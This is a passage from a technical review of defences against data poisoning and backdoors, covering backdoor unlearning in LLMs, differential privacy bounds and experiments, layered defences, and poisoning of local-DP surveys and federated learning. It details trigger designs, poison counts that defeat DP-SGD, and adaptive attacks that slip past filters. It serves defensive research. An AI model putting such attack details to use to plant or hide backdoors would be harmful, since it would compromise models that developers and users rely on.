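In two studies from 2026, researchers tried to remove one backdoor in a way that would also remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) used six models with up to eight backdoors each. To remove one backdoor, they put its trigger into ordinary text and trained the model to continue as if the trigger were not there. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that made it switch to German also suppressed the one that made it switch to French. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect.

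The transfer was uneven, and backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Removing one backdoor also removed another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other directly would have. Every trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form.

A defender who knows of no backdoor in a model could plant one and then remove it, aiming to remove any existing backdoor as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, treating the original trigger and response as unknown. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original trigger kept working or began to set off the defender's response instead. After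 the researchers trained the defender's backdoor away, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

Backdoors were harder to remove when several were planted together, and the first step erased only about 36% of them. One treated model behaved normally but still had traces of the original trigger in its intermediate layers. It could still detect the trigger without acting on it. This resembles the pirate training, which suppressed a backdoor that later returned, but Huang and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would return.

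### What the defender has to know

A backdoor is easiest to remove when the defender knows the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked words. After recovering the triggers, its defence reduced average attack success from 95% to 1% using only 512 clean prompts, with almost no change in ordinary performance.

Even when the defender knows the trigger, the result depends on the training objective. One common approach raises the loss on triggered examples that carry the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) point out in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that this can redirect a backdoor instead of removing it. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article "sport". Training that lowers the probability of "sport" must raise the probability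 of other labels, and the trigger may end up producing "business" every time. The measured attack success rate would then be zero, although the trigger would still control the answer. They instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger.

The next table compares what the defenders knew during training. The researchers themselves always knew the trigger, which they needed to measure the result.

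| Treatment | Trigger | Bad behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* | Unknown | Known | Backdoor could persist and become more exact |
| Altered activations, Sheshadri and colleagues | Unknown or approximately known | Roughly known | Large improvement in all five models |
| German questions answered in English, Souly and colleagues | Unknown | Known | Below 30% or near zero |
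| Clean agent training, Zhan and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | 7–20% remained |
| Planted backdoor, Huang and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs |
| Recovered trigger, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Recovered first | Not needed | 1% remained on average |

A defender who knows the backdoor behaviour can still fail to remove it if the search covers only prompts without the trigger. Knowing the behaviour helps more when the defender can induce it inside the model, or when the training examples directly contradict it. Backdoors are also easier to remove with long fine-tuning on clean data, or when they are confined to a few parameters. They last longer when the attacker controls the whole model and trains the behaviour in thoroughly, and when later training contains nothing that resembles the trigger. The effect of model size is unclear.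 Larger models retained backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents*, but neither the Llama replication nor the coding agents consistently showed the same trend.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that a treated model is clean. The low success rates in the table were measured using the real trigger. A defender who never finds the trigger cannot run that test, and may be unable to tell a successful treatment from one that has only made the backdoor more specific to its trigger.

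## Differential privacy: what it proves about poisoning and what experiments show

Removing a backdoor from a finished model is hard largely because the defender does not know what to look for. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting the influence of every training record, clean or poisoned. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose data appears in a dataset. If one patient's record barely changes the distribution of models that training might produce, the finished model reveals little about that patient. For the same reason, an attacker who controls a single record can barely change that distribution.

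Differential privacy's guarantee against poisoning holds for every possible attack, but it weakens exponentially as the attacker controls more records. In experiments, differentially private training has often stopped attacks that poisoned far too many records for the guarantee to cover, and researchers disagree about why.

### The bound for k poisoned records

A differentially private training procedure M is random, so training twice on the same data gives different models. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

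P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A 20% chance could rise to at most 22.1%. A nonzero δ adds a small amount to this limit.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on poisoning from this definition. The attacker knows the whole dataset and the training procedure, but not the random noise the procedure will draw. An attack cost C measures how far a trained model is from what the attacker wants. For example, C could be 0 if the model lets a certain spam message through and 1 if the model blocks it. The attacker changes, adds or deletes up to k records to minimise J(D), the average of C over all the models that training on a dataset D might produce.

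Suppose first that δ = 0 and that the attacker changes one record, which turns D into D₁. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds a, taken over all a from zero upwards. Applying the definition to the set of models whose cost exceeds a gives

J(D) = ∫ P(C(M(D)) > a) da ≤ ∫ e^ε · P(C(M(D₁)) > a) da = e^ε · J(D₁).

One change therefore cannot push the cost below e^(−ε) J(D). To reach a dataset with k changes, the attacker can go through a chain of datasets D₁, D₂, …, D_k, each differing from the one before in a single record. Every step multiplies the lower limit by another e^(−ε), so

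J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

Cutting the cost by a factor of τ therefore takes at least (ln τ)/ε changes. With ε = 0.1, a tenfold cut takes at least 24 changes. If the attacker instead wants to raise a model's loss, then by the same argument k changes can multiply the average loss by at most e^(kε).

The limit falls exponentially as the number of changes grows. With ε = 0.1, ten changes could reduce the cost to 0.37 of its original value, and 100 changes could reduce it to 0.000045. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Keeping the limit at one half against that many changes would require an ε of about 0.0028. The experiments described below mostly use values between 0.5 and 8.

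A positive δ weakens the limit further, because the allowance accumulates along the chain. If the cost can never exceed C_max, the limit becomes

J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) · [J(D) − C_max · δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)],

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Take ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, an original cost of 0.5 and a maximum cost of 1. After five changes the limit is 0.0034. After 12, the accumulated allowance has grown to about 0.95, which is more than the original cost, so the limit is zero.

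A limit of zero means only that the proof no longer rules out complete success by an attack with 12 records. The attacker would still have to find 12 records that achieve this against the actual training procedure, and such records may not exist.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private versions of two simple models, logistic regression and ridge regression, but the attacks had less effect than the theoretical limit allows. On an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, changing ten points had little effect, but the attacks became steadily more effective as the number of changed points rose from 20 to 100. Attacks on real data also worked when the attacker could change enough records. One made a model tend to classify a group of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. Another changed 100 of 1,598 red wine records, or 6.3%, and made a private model with ε = 1 give a poor wine a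 much higher rating. The gap between the attacks and the limit may be there because the proof doesn't account for how the model learns, or because stronger attacks haven't been found yet.

Poisoning can also test a claim of privacy. If changing one record makes some outcome occur in 60% of training runs instead of 10%, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8, and any claim of a smaller value is wrong. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses new poisoning attacks in this way to investigate how private DP-SGD is in practice.

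### Voting among many private models

The definition also limits how much more likely an attacker's preferred outcome can become. With δ = 0, k poisoned records can multiply its probability by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε = 0.1 and 99% of the models trained on clean data would classify a photograph correctly. With 39 poisoned records, the share that misclassify it could rise from 1% to at most 49.4%. A defender who trained many models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and took a majority vote would still get the right answer. With 40 records, the bound exceeds 50%, so the majority vote is no longer guaranteed to be right.

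*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops certificates of this kind for DP-SGD. A single pair of ε and δ describes a training procedure only roughly, so the method uses the smallest valid δ for every ε, which gives tighter limits. It also adds random noise to test inputs, so the certificate can cover an attacker who both poisons a set number of training records and puts a sufficiently small trigger in the test image. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Estimating the vote requires many training runs, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for a large language model.

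### One attacker, many records

The guarantee applies to each record rather than each person. If one person contributes 50 reviews to a dataset and each review is a record with ε = 0.1, that person's reviews together can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^5, or about 148. A developer can treat all of one user's data as a single record, but this requires more noise for the same ε. It also helps only if the developer can tell which data came from the same person. An attacker who opens 50 accounts still controls 50 records, and web pages often carry no reliable information about who wrote them.

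*VaultGemma* (2025) reports on a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. The same document could be sampled up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and repeated sequences count as separate records.

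A poisoned document of 1,500 tokens spans at least two sequences, so in the worst case, with seven copies, it would account for at least 14 records. The limit derived by Ma and colleagues reaches zero at 13 records, given VaultGemma's ε and δ and an attack cost of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. One document might therefore exhaust the formal guarantee. The noise could still stop such an attack in practice, but the Google team tested the model for memorised text, not for resistance to poisoning.

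### What clipping and noise do to poison

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, before adding noise. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, where σ is the noise multiplier. The value of ε depends on the noise multiplier, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee.

Suppose training takes 10,000 steps with σ = 1. The noise from all the steps adds up to about √10,000 = 100 times the clipping norm in any one direction. A record that appears in ten of those steps can move the model by at most ten times the clipping norm, about a tenth of the noise. A hundred such records, all poisoned to push in the same direction, could move it by up to 1,000 times the clipping norm, about ten times the noise. This calculation ignores the gradients from clean records, which may counteract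 the poisoned ones, but it shows why both clipping and noise work better against a few poisoned records than against many.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested DP-SGD and a variant, mostly at settings too weak to protect privacy. They had noticed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. Clipping should reduce the difference in length.

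To test indiscriminate poisoning, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish dresses from coats in photographs. When the attacker added examples with randomly flipped labels, equal to 40% of the clean data, accuracy was 2.8% lower than that of a clean model. Clipping reduced that loss to 1.1%, and adding noise as well did not reduce it further.

Clipping did not help against a stronger attack that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017. With the same amount of poison, the relative loss of accuracy was 17.8% without a defence and 21.7% with a clipping norm of 2. The poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 dress images of two kinds. Such concentrated poison also defeats nearest-neighbour filters. The classifier first learned to separate the poisoned images and only then adjusted to the clean ones. Clipping increased the average length of the poisoned gradients from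 2.5 to 3.6 times that of the clean ones. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic because the images look nothing like normal training data.

DP-SGD worked best against targeted poisoning, provided the attacker had only one poisoned example. In a model that classified customers by their purchases, clipping reduced the attack success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than 10% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave almost the same protection with a 15% loss.

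When the attacker could use several poisoned examples on the purchase data, clipping alone left the success rate above 94%. It raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4 and lowered accuracy by about 1%. Strong noise cut the success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy, which made it practically useless. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while the gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise eventually obscures what remains to be learned.

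Geiping and colleagues found a similarly large loss of accuracy when they tested differential privacy against *Witches' Brew*, their clean-label attack on single photographs. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and let each colour value change by up to 16. Adding enough noise to push the attack's success rate below 15% reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 20%. They still considered strong differential privacy the only existing defence that could even partly mitigate the attack, but they expected private training to be even harder on ImageNet.

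### Dividing the data among teachers

In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), another private training method, the developer divides the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the labels of unlabelled public images, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Each private record reaches only one teacher, so ten poisoned records can change at most ten votes on any image. Random noise in the vote counts and a limit on how many images the teachers label provide the privacy guarantee.

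*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) compares PATE with DP-SGD and with two label differential privacy methods, ALIBI and LP-2ST. Label differential privacy protects only the labels, so its definition compares datasets that differ in one label. Both methods randomise the labels during training, which should weaken the association between a trigger and the attacker's label, and this takes less noise than protecting whole records. But the formal guarantee does not cover a trigger patch, because adding one changes the image as well as its label. It also does not cover clean-label poison, which leaves the labels unchanged.

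The researchers fine-tuned the final part of an existing image network on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a small patch on half the images of one class, or 5% of the dataset, and relabelled them as another class. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 98.1% of patched test images and accuracy on clean images was 91.2%.

PATE gave the best combination of accuracy and protection when the researchers added no noise to the teachers' votes, but without noise it provides no differential privacy. Much of the benefit came from a threshold that let the student learn from an image only if enough teachers agreed on its label, which was 180 of 200 at the setting chosen for CIFAR-10. A patched image can split the teachers between its real class and the attacker's, which keeps it out of the student's training data. Adding noise reduced the attack's success but also sharply reduced accuracy.

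Razmi and colleagues then reduced the poison to 10% of the images in one class and looked for the weakest privacy setting that kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%. The results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.0% | Infinite (no privacy) | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 (labels only) | 59 seconds |
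| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 seconds |

The ε values for label privacy are not comparable with the one for DP-SGD, because they protect different things. Ten percent of a class is about 500 images. With ε = 2, the theoretical bound stops being informative long before 500 changes, so it does not explain why DP-SGD almost completely stopped the attack in the experiment.

### Does privacy provide the protection?

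Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that differential privacy does not defeat poisoning. They think private training methods resist poisoning because they use techniques that already limit outliers, such as clipping. To isolate the effect of privacy, they used a form of private logistic regression that adds a random term to the training objective and does not clip gradients. As ε grows, the random term vanishes and the method becomes ordinary logistic regression.

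The attacker chose one test example and replaced five training records with copies of it that had the wrong label. The researchers measured vulnerability as

V = (L_private, poisoned − L_ordinary, clean) / (L_ordinary, poisoned − L_ordinary, clean),

where each L is a model's loss on the chosen example. A perfect defence scores 0, and a model as vulnerable as an undefended one scores 1. For images of the digits 3 and 5, the median score was 9.2 with ε = 2, 16.5 with ε = 1 and 27.3 with ε = 0.5. More privacy made the result worse. Accuracy also fell, from almost 100% to 91.4% with ε = 0.5.

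These results are consistent with the bound of Ma and colleagues, which compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 0.1 on an example before poisoning and 0.3 after it, while a private model has a loss of 0.9 before and 1.0 after. Poison hardly affects the private model, as the bound predicts. But V is (1.0 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 4.5, because the private model already had a high loss on this example before poisoning. Whether that counts as greater vulnerability depends on what the defender is worried about. An attacker who wants a particular email to get past a filter benefits whether the error comes from poison or from private training, but one who wants to control the model in a way that the developer did not already accept gains little.

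Oprea and Jagielski found that the examples most affected by poisoning tended to be the ones that private models most often misclassified. The correlation between poisoning error and private accuracy was −0.83 for the digits and −0.96 for an artificial dataset. A test that measures only average accuracy can miss this overlap.

They then tried clipping without noise. At three clipping norms, the clipped model was less vulnerable than an ordinary one in 45%, 60% and 50% of cases, with accuracy between 93.0% and 95.3%. An even smaller norm reduced accuracy to 88.0% and made the typical example more vulnerable. Clipping was clearly better than the private method, which made even the less affected examples more vulnerable at every setting, but it was not a dependable defence. The attack was simple, and the researchers note that one designed with clipping in mind might do better.

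The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether noise helps. Hong and colleagues found that clipping alone accounted for all the benefit against flipped labels, and the version of PATE that did best in Razmi and colleagues' tests had no noise. But when several purchase records were poisoned, only strong noise lowered the attack's success rate, and Razmi and colleagues found that adding noise to DP-SGD generally reduced both backdoor success and accuracy. They conclude that private training can be an effective defence and that differences in tuning explain why earlier studies disagreed.

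The researchers also found that, with the same noise multiplier, changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the clipping norm greatly altered the backdoor's success. At one low learning rate, a model with strong noise and a small clipping norm seemed to learn the repetitive trigger better than it learned ordinary images. Two models with the same ε may differ widely in how well they resist the attack. The researchers took the backdoor's measured success rate into account when choosing their settings, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot measure that rate.

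### The cost for language models

Pretraining with differential privacy makes a language model much less capable. In the table, Gemma 3 1B is a newer Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019. The first four measures come from *VaultGemma*. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and are average FactScores, which estimate how much of a model's writing is factually correct.

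| Measure | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation of a text | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| FactScore, texts about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
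| FactScore, texts about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

The Google team describes the private model as about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. The largest gap is in general knowledge, perhaps because some facts appear in only a few documents and DP-SGD limits how much the model can learn from each record. The comparison somewhat overstates how much performance is lost to privacy, since VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. Tests found no memorised training text in VaultGemma, but they did find some in every earlier Gemma model.

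Private training is also hard to scale. The noise added at each step does not grow with the batch size, so larger batches make it smaller relative to the useful signal. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per batch for 100,000 steps, on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make such large batches practical.

Fine-tuning an existing model privately takes much less compute than training one privately from scratch, but it limits the influence only of the fine-tuning data. The guarantee does not cover backdoors or private information that entered the model during non-private pretraining.

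### Poisoning tests on language models

The clearest test of DP-SGD against a backdoor in a language model comes from Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*. They fine-tuned Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 67,349 training examples to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some of the examples and changed their labels to the one the attacker wanted. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

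| Poisoned records | Share of data | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records but had almost no effect on one planted with 3,367, so testing the defence at only one of these poison levels would mislead a developer. A model trained on clean data without differential privacy was 95.8% accurate. Private training lowered this by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points with ε = 8 and by 5.4 to 7.6 with ε = 1.

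Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by the group bound. In their account, clipping and noise can suppress a few poisoned records as outliers, but thousands form a group whose gradients all point the same way. The general trend fits this explanation, but the measured success rates don't. When δ is negligible, the bound depends only on the product kε, which is 536 for 67 records with ε = 8 and 673 for 673 records with ε = 1. The bound is similarly uninformative in both cases, yet the success rates were 3.6% and 50.2%. The number of poisoned records mattered far more than ε, which had little effect at any poison level. This would make sense if clipping provided most of the protection, as Oprea and Jagielski argue, though only a run with clipping and no noise could confirm it.

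ONION, a simpler defence that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in context, did better than DP-SGD against large amounts of poison. It kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poison level and lowered accuracy by about two points. It removed the trigger "cf" from every test sentence that contained it. A trigger made of ordinary words in a natural order would be harder for ONION to find, whereas DP-SGD does not depend on the trigger looking strange. The experiment did not test poison designed to survive either defence, and it used a two-way classifier rather than a model that writes text.

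*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies a somewhat different attack, in which poison makes a language model reveal a secret from someone else's training data. DP-SGD stopped the model from producing the secret as its most likely answer. But the attack still left a trace in the model's loss, so an attacker who could measure the loss on a list of candidate secrets could pick out the right one. A defender who checked only the model's output would have wrongly concluded that DP-SGD had worked.

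In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced an attack's success rate from nearly 100% to zero, but it also erased more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning on tasks that required new abilities. The attacker supplied the code that runs the model, not just data, so the malicious code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off.

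Noise is also a poor defence when the attacker runs the server in federated learning. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested a server that plants a backdoor in a language model while combining updates from honest participants. The participants clipped their updates and added noise before sending them. The noise made it harder for the server to reconstruct the participants' data, which it used to prepare the poison, but the backdoor remained. Clipping and noise also reduced the average of seven performance scores from 7.69 to 3.69 in full fine-tuning without poison.

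## Using the three defences together

Anomaly detection, adversarial training and differential privacy fail under different conditions, so a developer might use all three by filtering the dataset, then training on altered inputs with DP-SGD. Suppose each defence alone stops 80% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attacks get past all three. If the same attacks defeat every defence, 20% still get through, and an attacker who knows about the defences will choose one of those attacks.

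### When a second layer helps

A second defence helps most when it works well against the kind of poison that the first leaves behind. In the film-review tests described earlier, DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records but not one planted with 673. If a filter deleted nine-tenths of the 673 records, the filter alone would achieve almost nothing, because 67 records were enough for a nearly perfect attack on an undefended model. Adding DP-SGD with ε = 8 after the filter could reduce the attack's success rate to about 4%, compared with 55% for DP-SGD alone. This estimate combines results from separate experiments and assumes that the surviving records are no more effective than the deleted ones.

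Phantom Transfer, by contrast, violates the assumptions of all three defences at once. Filters miss its poisoned answers, which are far too numerous for the differential privacy bound to be useful. Adversarial training searches for small changes to an input, but the planted preference doesn't depend on one. Draganov and colleagues did not test differentially private or adversarial training, so either might still weaken the attack in practice.

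### When one defence weakens another

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed the evidence on how defending a model against one risk changes its exposure to others. They conjecture that most of these side effects come from overfitting and memorising individual records.

One such risk is membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Adversarial training makes this easier, because the model memorises altered versions of its training examples and some records gain influence over it. Deleting outliers and retraining can have a similar effect, because the new model memorises records that were previously safer. Differential privacy makes membership inference harder, but it can leave training examples closer to the boundary between classes, where a small change to an input is enough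 to cause an error. The evidence for this last effect is mixed, since some DP-SGD settings seem to make models more robust.

All three defences also tend to be worst for rare data. Filters flag too many records from minority groups, while adversarial training and differential privacy widen gaps in accuracy between groups or classes. Using them together could make these problems worse, though the survey does not measure the combined effect. Adversarial training can also strengthen backdoors with visible triggers.

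Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) tested combinations of defences in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. They argue that two defences conflict if the later one overwrites the earlier one's changes, or if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a data owner can plant a harmless backdoor in a dataset as a watermark, to check later whether a model was trained on that data. Fine-tuning on clean data, a common way to remove malicious backdoors, made this watermark undetectable in a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

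A rule based on these two causes correctly predicted the outcome for 27 of 30 pairs of defences. One of its three errors involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which deletes parameters that seem to store a backdoor. Pruning cut accuracy on adversarially altered images of clothing from 76.6% to 46.0%, and on altered photographs of faces from 37.4% to zero. The researchers found no setting that removed the conflict. They suspect that the same parameters store both the backdoor and the resistance to altered images. Accuracy on ordinary images rose in both cases, so a developer who checked only this measure would have seen an improvement.

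Other combinations worked better. Fine-tuning on clean data remained effective on the clothing images when the researchers added a watermark to the model's answers and a method for explaining them. The backdoor's success rate was 9.8%, compared with almost 100% without a defence, and accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 89.5%. Even without a working backdoor, the success rate would be about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the attacker's class. On the faces, the backdoor still succeeded 66.7% of the time, but fine-tuning alone had also done badly there. Pruning combined with a fairness constraint and explanations did better on the faces, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 0.1%, with accuracy of 69.4%, down from 80.3% without a defence. The added defences in these combinations address other risks, so the results show compatibility rather than extra protection against poisoning.

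Duddu, Zhang and Asokan did not test filtering, adversarial training and differential privacy together. They excluded filtering because earlier work had shown it was not robust, and left pairs of defences that both act during training for future research. They cite evidence that simply combining adversarial training with DP-SGD makes a model generalise worse, but they also cite redesigned methods that combine the two and preserve the privacy guarantee.

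The differential privacy guarantee does not survive every combination with the other two defences. Standard adversarial training alters each example using only that example and the current model, so DP-SGD can clip the resulting gradient as usual. The version that trains on simulated poison alters some examples so that their gradients match those of others. One record can then affect many gradients, and the usual calculation of ε no longer applies. A filter fitted to the whole dataset causes the same problem, because one record can change which others the filter deletes. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan treat changes made to the data before private training as adding no privacy loss, but this is not true in general unless the change to each record depends only on that record.

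### Local differential privacy and fake reports

The form of differential privacy discussed so far relies on a trusted developer, who holds the raw data and adds noise during training. Under local differential privacy, each user adds noise to their data before sending it, so the collector never sees the true data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) reports that Google has used it to collect Chrome users' homepages, Apple to identify popular emojis, and Microsoft to collect data on application use in Windows 10.

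The collector pays for this privacy by losing the ability to check individual reports. For any two true values v₁ and v₂ and any report y, local differential privacy requires

P(y | v₁) ≤ e^ε · P(y | v₂).

When ε is small, any honest user is nearly as likely as any other to send a given report, so a fake report looks like an honest one with unlucky noise.

Correcting for the noise then magnifies the fake reports. Suppose a browser company wants to know how many of its million users have a certain website as their homepage, and the true number is 100,000. Each browser sends the true answer with probability 0.55 and the opposite answer with probability 0.45, which gives an ε of about 0.2. The expected number of "yes" reports is

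100,000 × 0.55 + 900,000 × 0.45 = 460,000,

or 46%. To correct for the noise, the company subtracts 0.45 and divides by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The result is (0.46 − 0.45)/0.1 = 10%, which is right.

Now an attacker adds 10,000 fake users who all report "yes" without adding noise. The share of "yes" reports rises to 470,000/1,010,000, or 46.53%, and the corrected estimate rises to 15.3%. In a survey without noise, the same fake users would have raised the result only to 10.9%. The increase in the corrected estimate is much larger than the roughly half a percentage point by which chance typically moves it. The company still can't detect the attack from the total, because honest users would send about the same number of "yes" reports if 15.3% of them really had that homepage.

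Weaker privacy reduces the damage. If browsers reported the true answer with probability 0.75, ε would be about 1.1, the company would divide by 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the attack would raise the estimate only to 11.4%.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that every non-interactive protocol, meaning one where the collector does not adapt its questions to earlier answers, has this problem. Among n users with yes-or-no data, m dishonest ones can shift the estimate in proportion to m/(εn), compared with about m/n if they lied in an ordinary survey. With d possible answers, the shift in the whole distribution grows to about m√d/(εn), up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 1 and 10,000 possible answers, the estimate could become useless if around 1% of users were dishonest, ignoring constant factors. Cheu and colleagues recommend checking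 that users' devices run the correct noise-adding software, or using cryptography to get the benefits of central noise without a trusted collector.

Cao and colleagues designed attacks that promote chosen items in such surveys. When 5% of users were fake, they moved ten randomly chosen items into the apparent top 15 on all three datasets they tried. They also proved that stronger privacy makes three common protocols easier to manipulate.

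Filtering sometimes solves the problem. In the OUE protocol, each report contains a yes-or-no entry for every item, and the fake users marked all ten target items. With ε = 1, fewer than four in a million honest reports would mark all ten. The attack raised the estimated shares of these items by a total of 158 percentage points, which is possible because the raw estimates don't have to add up to 100%. Forcing them to total 100% cut the gain to 46 points, and detecting fake users cut it almost to zero. In OLH, a protocol that compresses each report, the gain was still 43 points with both countermeasures. Later work, including *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining Protocols* (2024) and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs* (2024), extended these attacks to protocols for finding items that often occur together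 and for analysing networks.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, the server often takes a plain average of the parameters that its clients, such as phones or hospitals, send back in each round of training. This gives every client a lot of influence over the result. If 18 of 20 clients send 1 for a parameter and two attackers want the average to be −1, each attacker only has to send (20 × (−1) − 18 × 1)/2 = −19.

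A server could reject a value as extreme as −19, but honest clients can also send unusual values. A hospital that treats mostly rare diseases will send different parameters from a general hospital, and a strict filter would remove information that the model can get only from that hospital. Local differential privacy makes filtering harder by adding noise to every client's parameters. As Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, the server can no longer judge an update by its size or by how well the resulting model performs. Some systems also use cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot inspect them individually.

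The server can still compare noisy updates with each other. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Wang, Tong and colleagues tested both on three private protocols with 20 clients. LDPSGD runs DP-SGD on each client, PrivateFL adds a layer that adapts the model to each client's data, and LDP-FL randomly replaces each parameter with one of two values. The table gives error rates on the clothing images for the most damaging of four attacks, none of which was adapted to the server's filtering. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

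| Protocol | No attack | Plain averaging, 10% malicious | Multi-Krum, 15% malicious | Trimmed mean, 15% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD | 22.4% | 90.0% | 30.6% | 38.7% |
| PrivateFL | 22.2% | 90.0% | 23.4% | 55.6% |
| LDP-FL | 18.9% | 89.0% | 19.0% | Not suitable |

Multi-Krum worked well here, but adaptive attacks, which kept the malicious parameters close enough to the honest ones to pass its filter, were much more effective. They raised the error rate of LDPSGD and PrivateFL with Multi-Krum above 60% with 15% malicious clients and to nearly 80% with 20%. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum was more resistant, and on the two simpler image collections, attacks needed 20–25% malicious clients to do significant damage. The adaptive attacker could read the honest clients' noisy reports, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

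Multi-Krum was easier to attack when clients held different mixes of classes. Two malicious clients out of 20 could then stop LDPSGD or PrivateFL from learning. The trimmed mean did not show the same pattern. With very uneven data, three malicious clients reduced LDPSGD's accuracy by only about 10%, perhaps because the attackers' own data was so unbalanced that their updates stood out.

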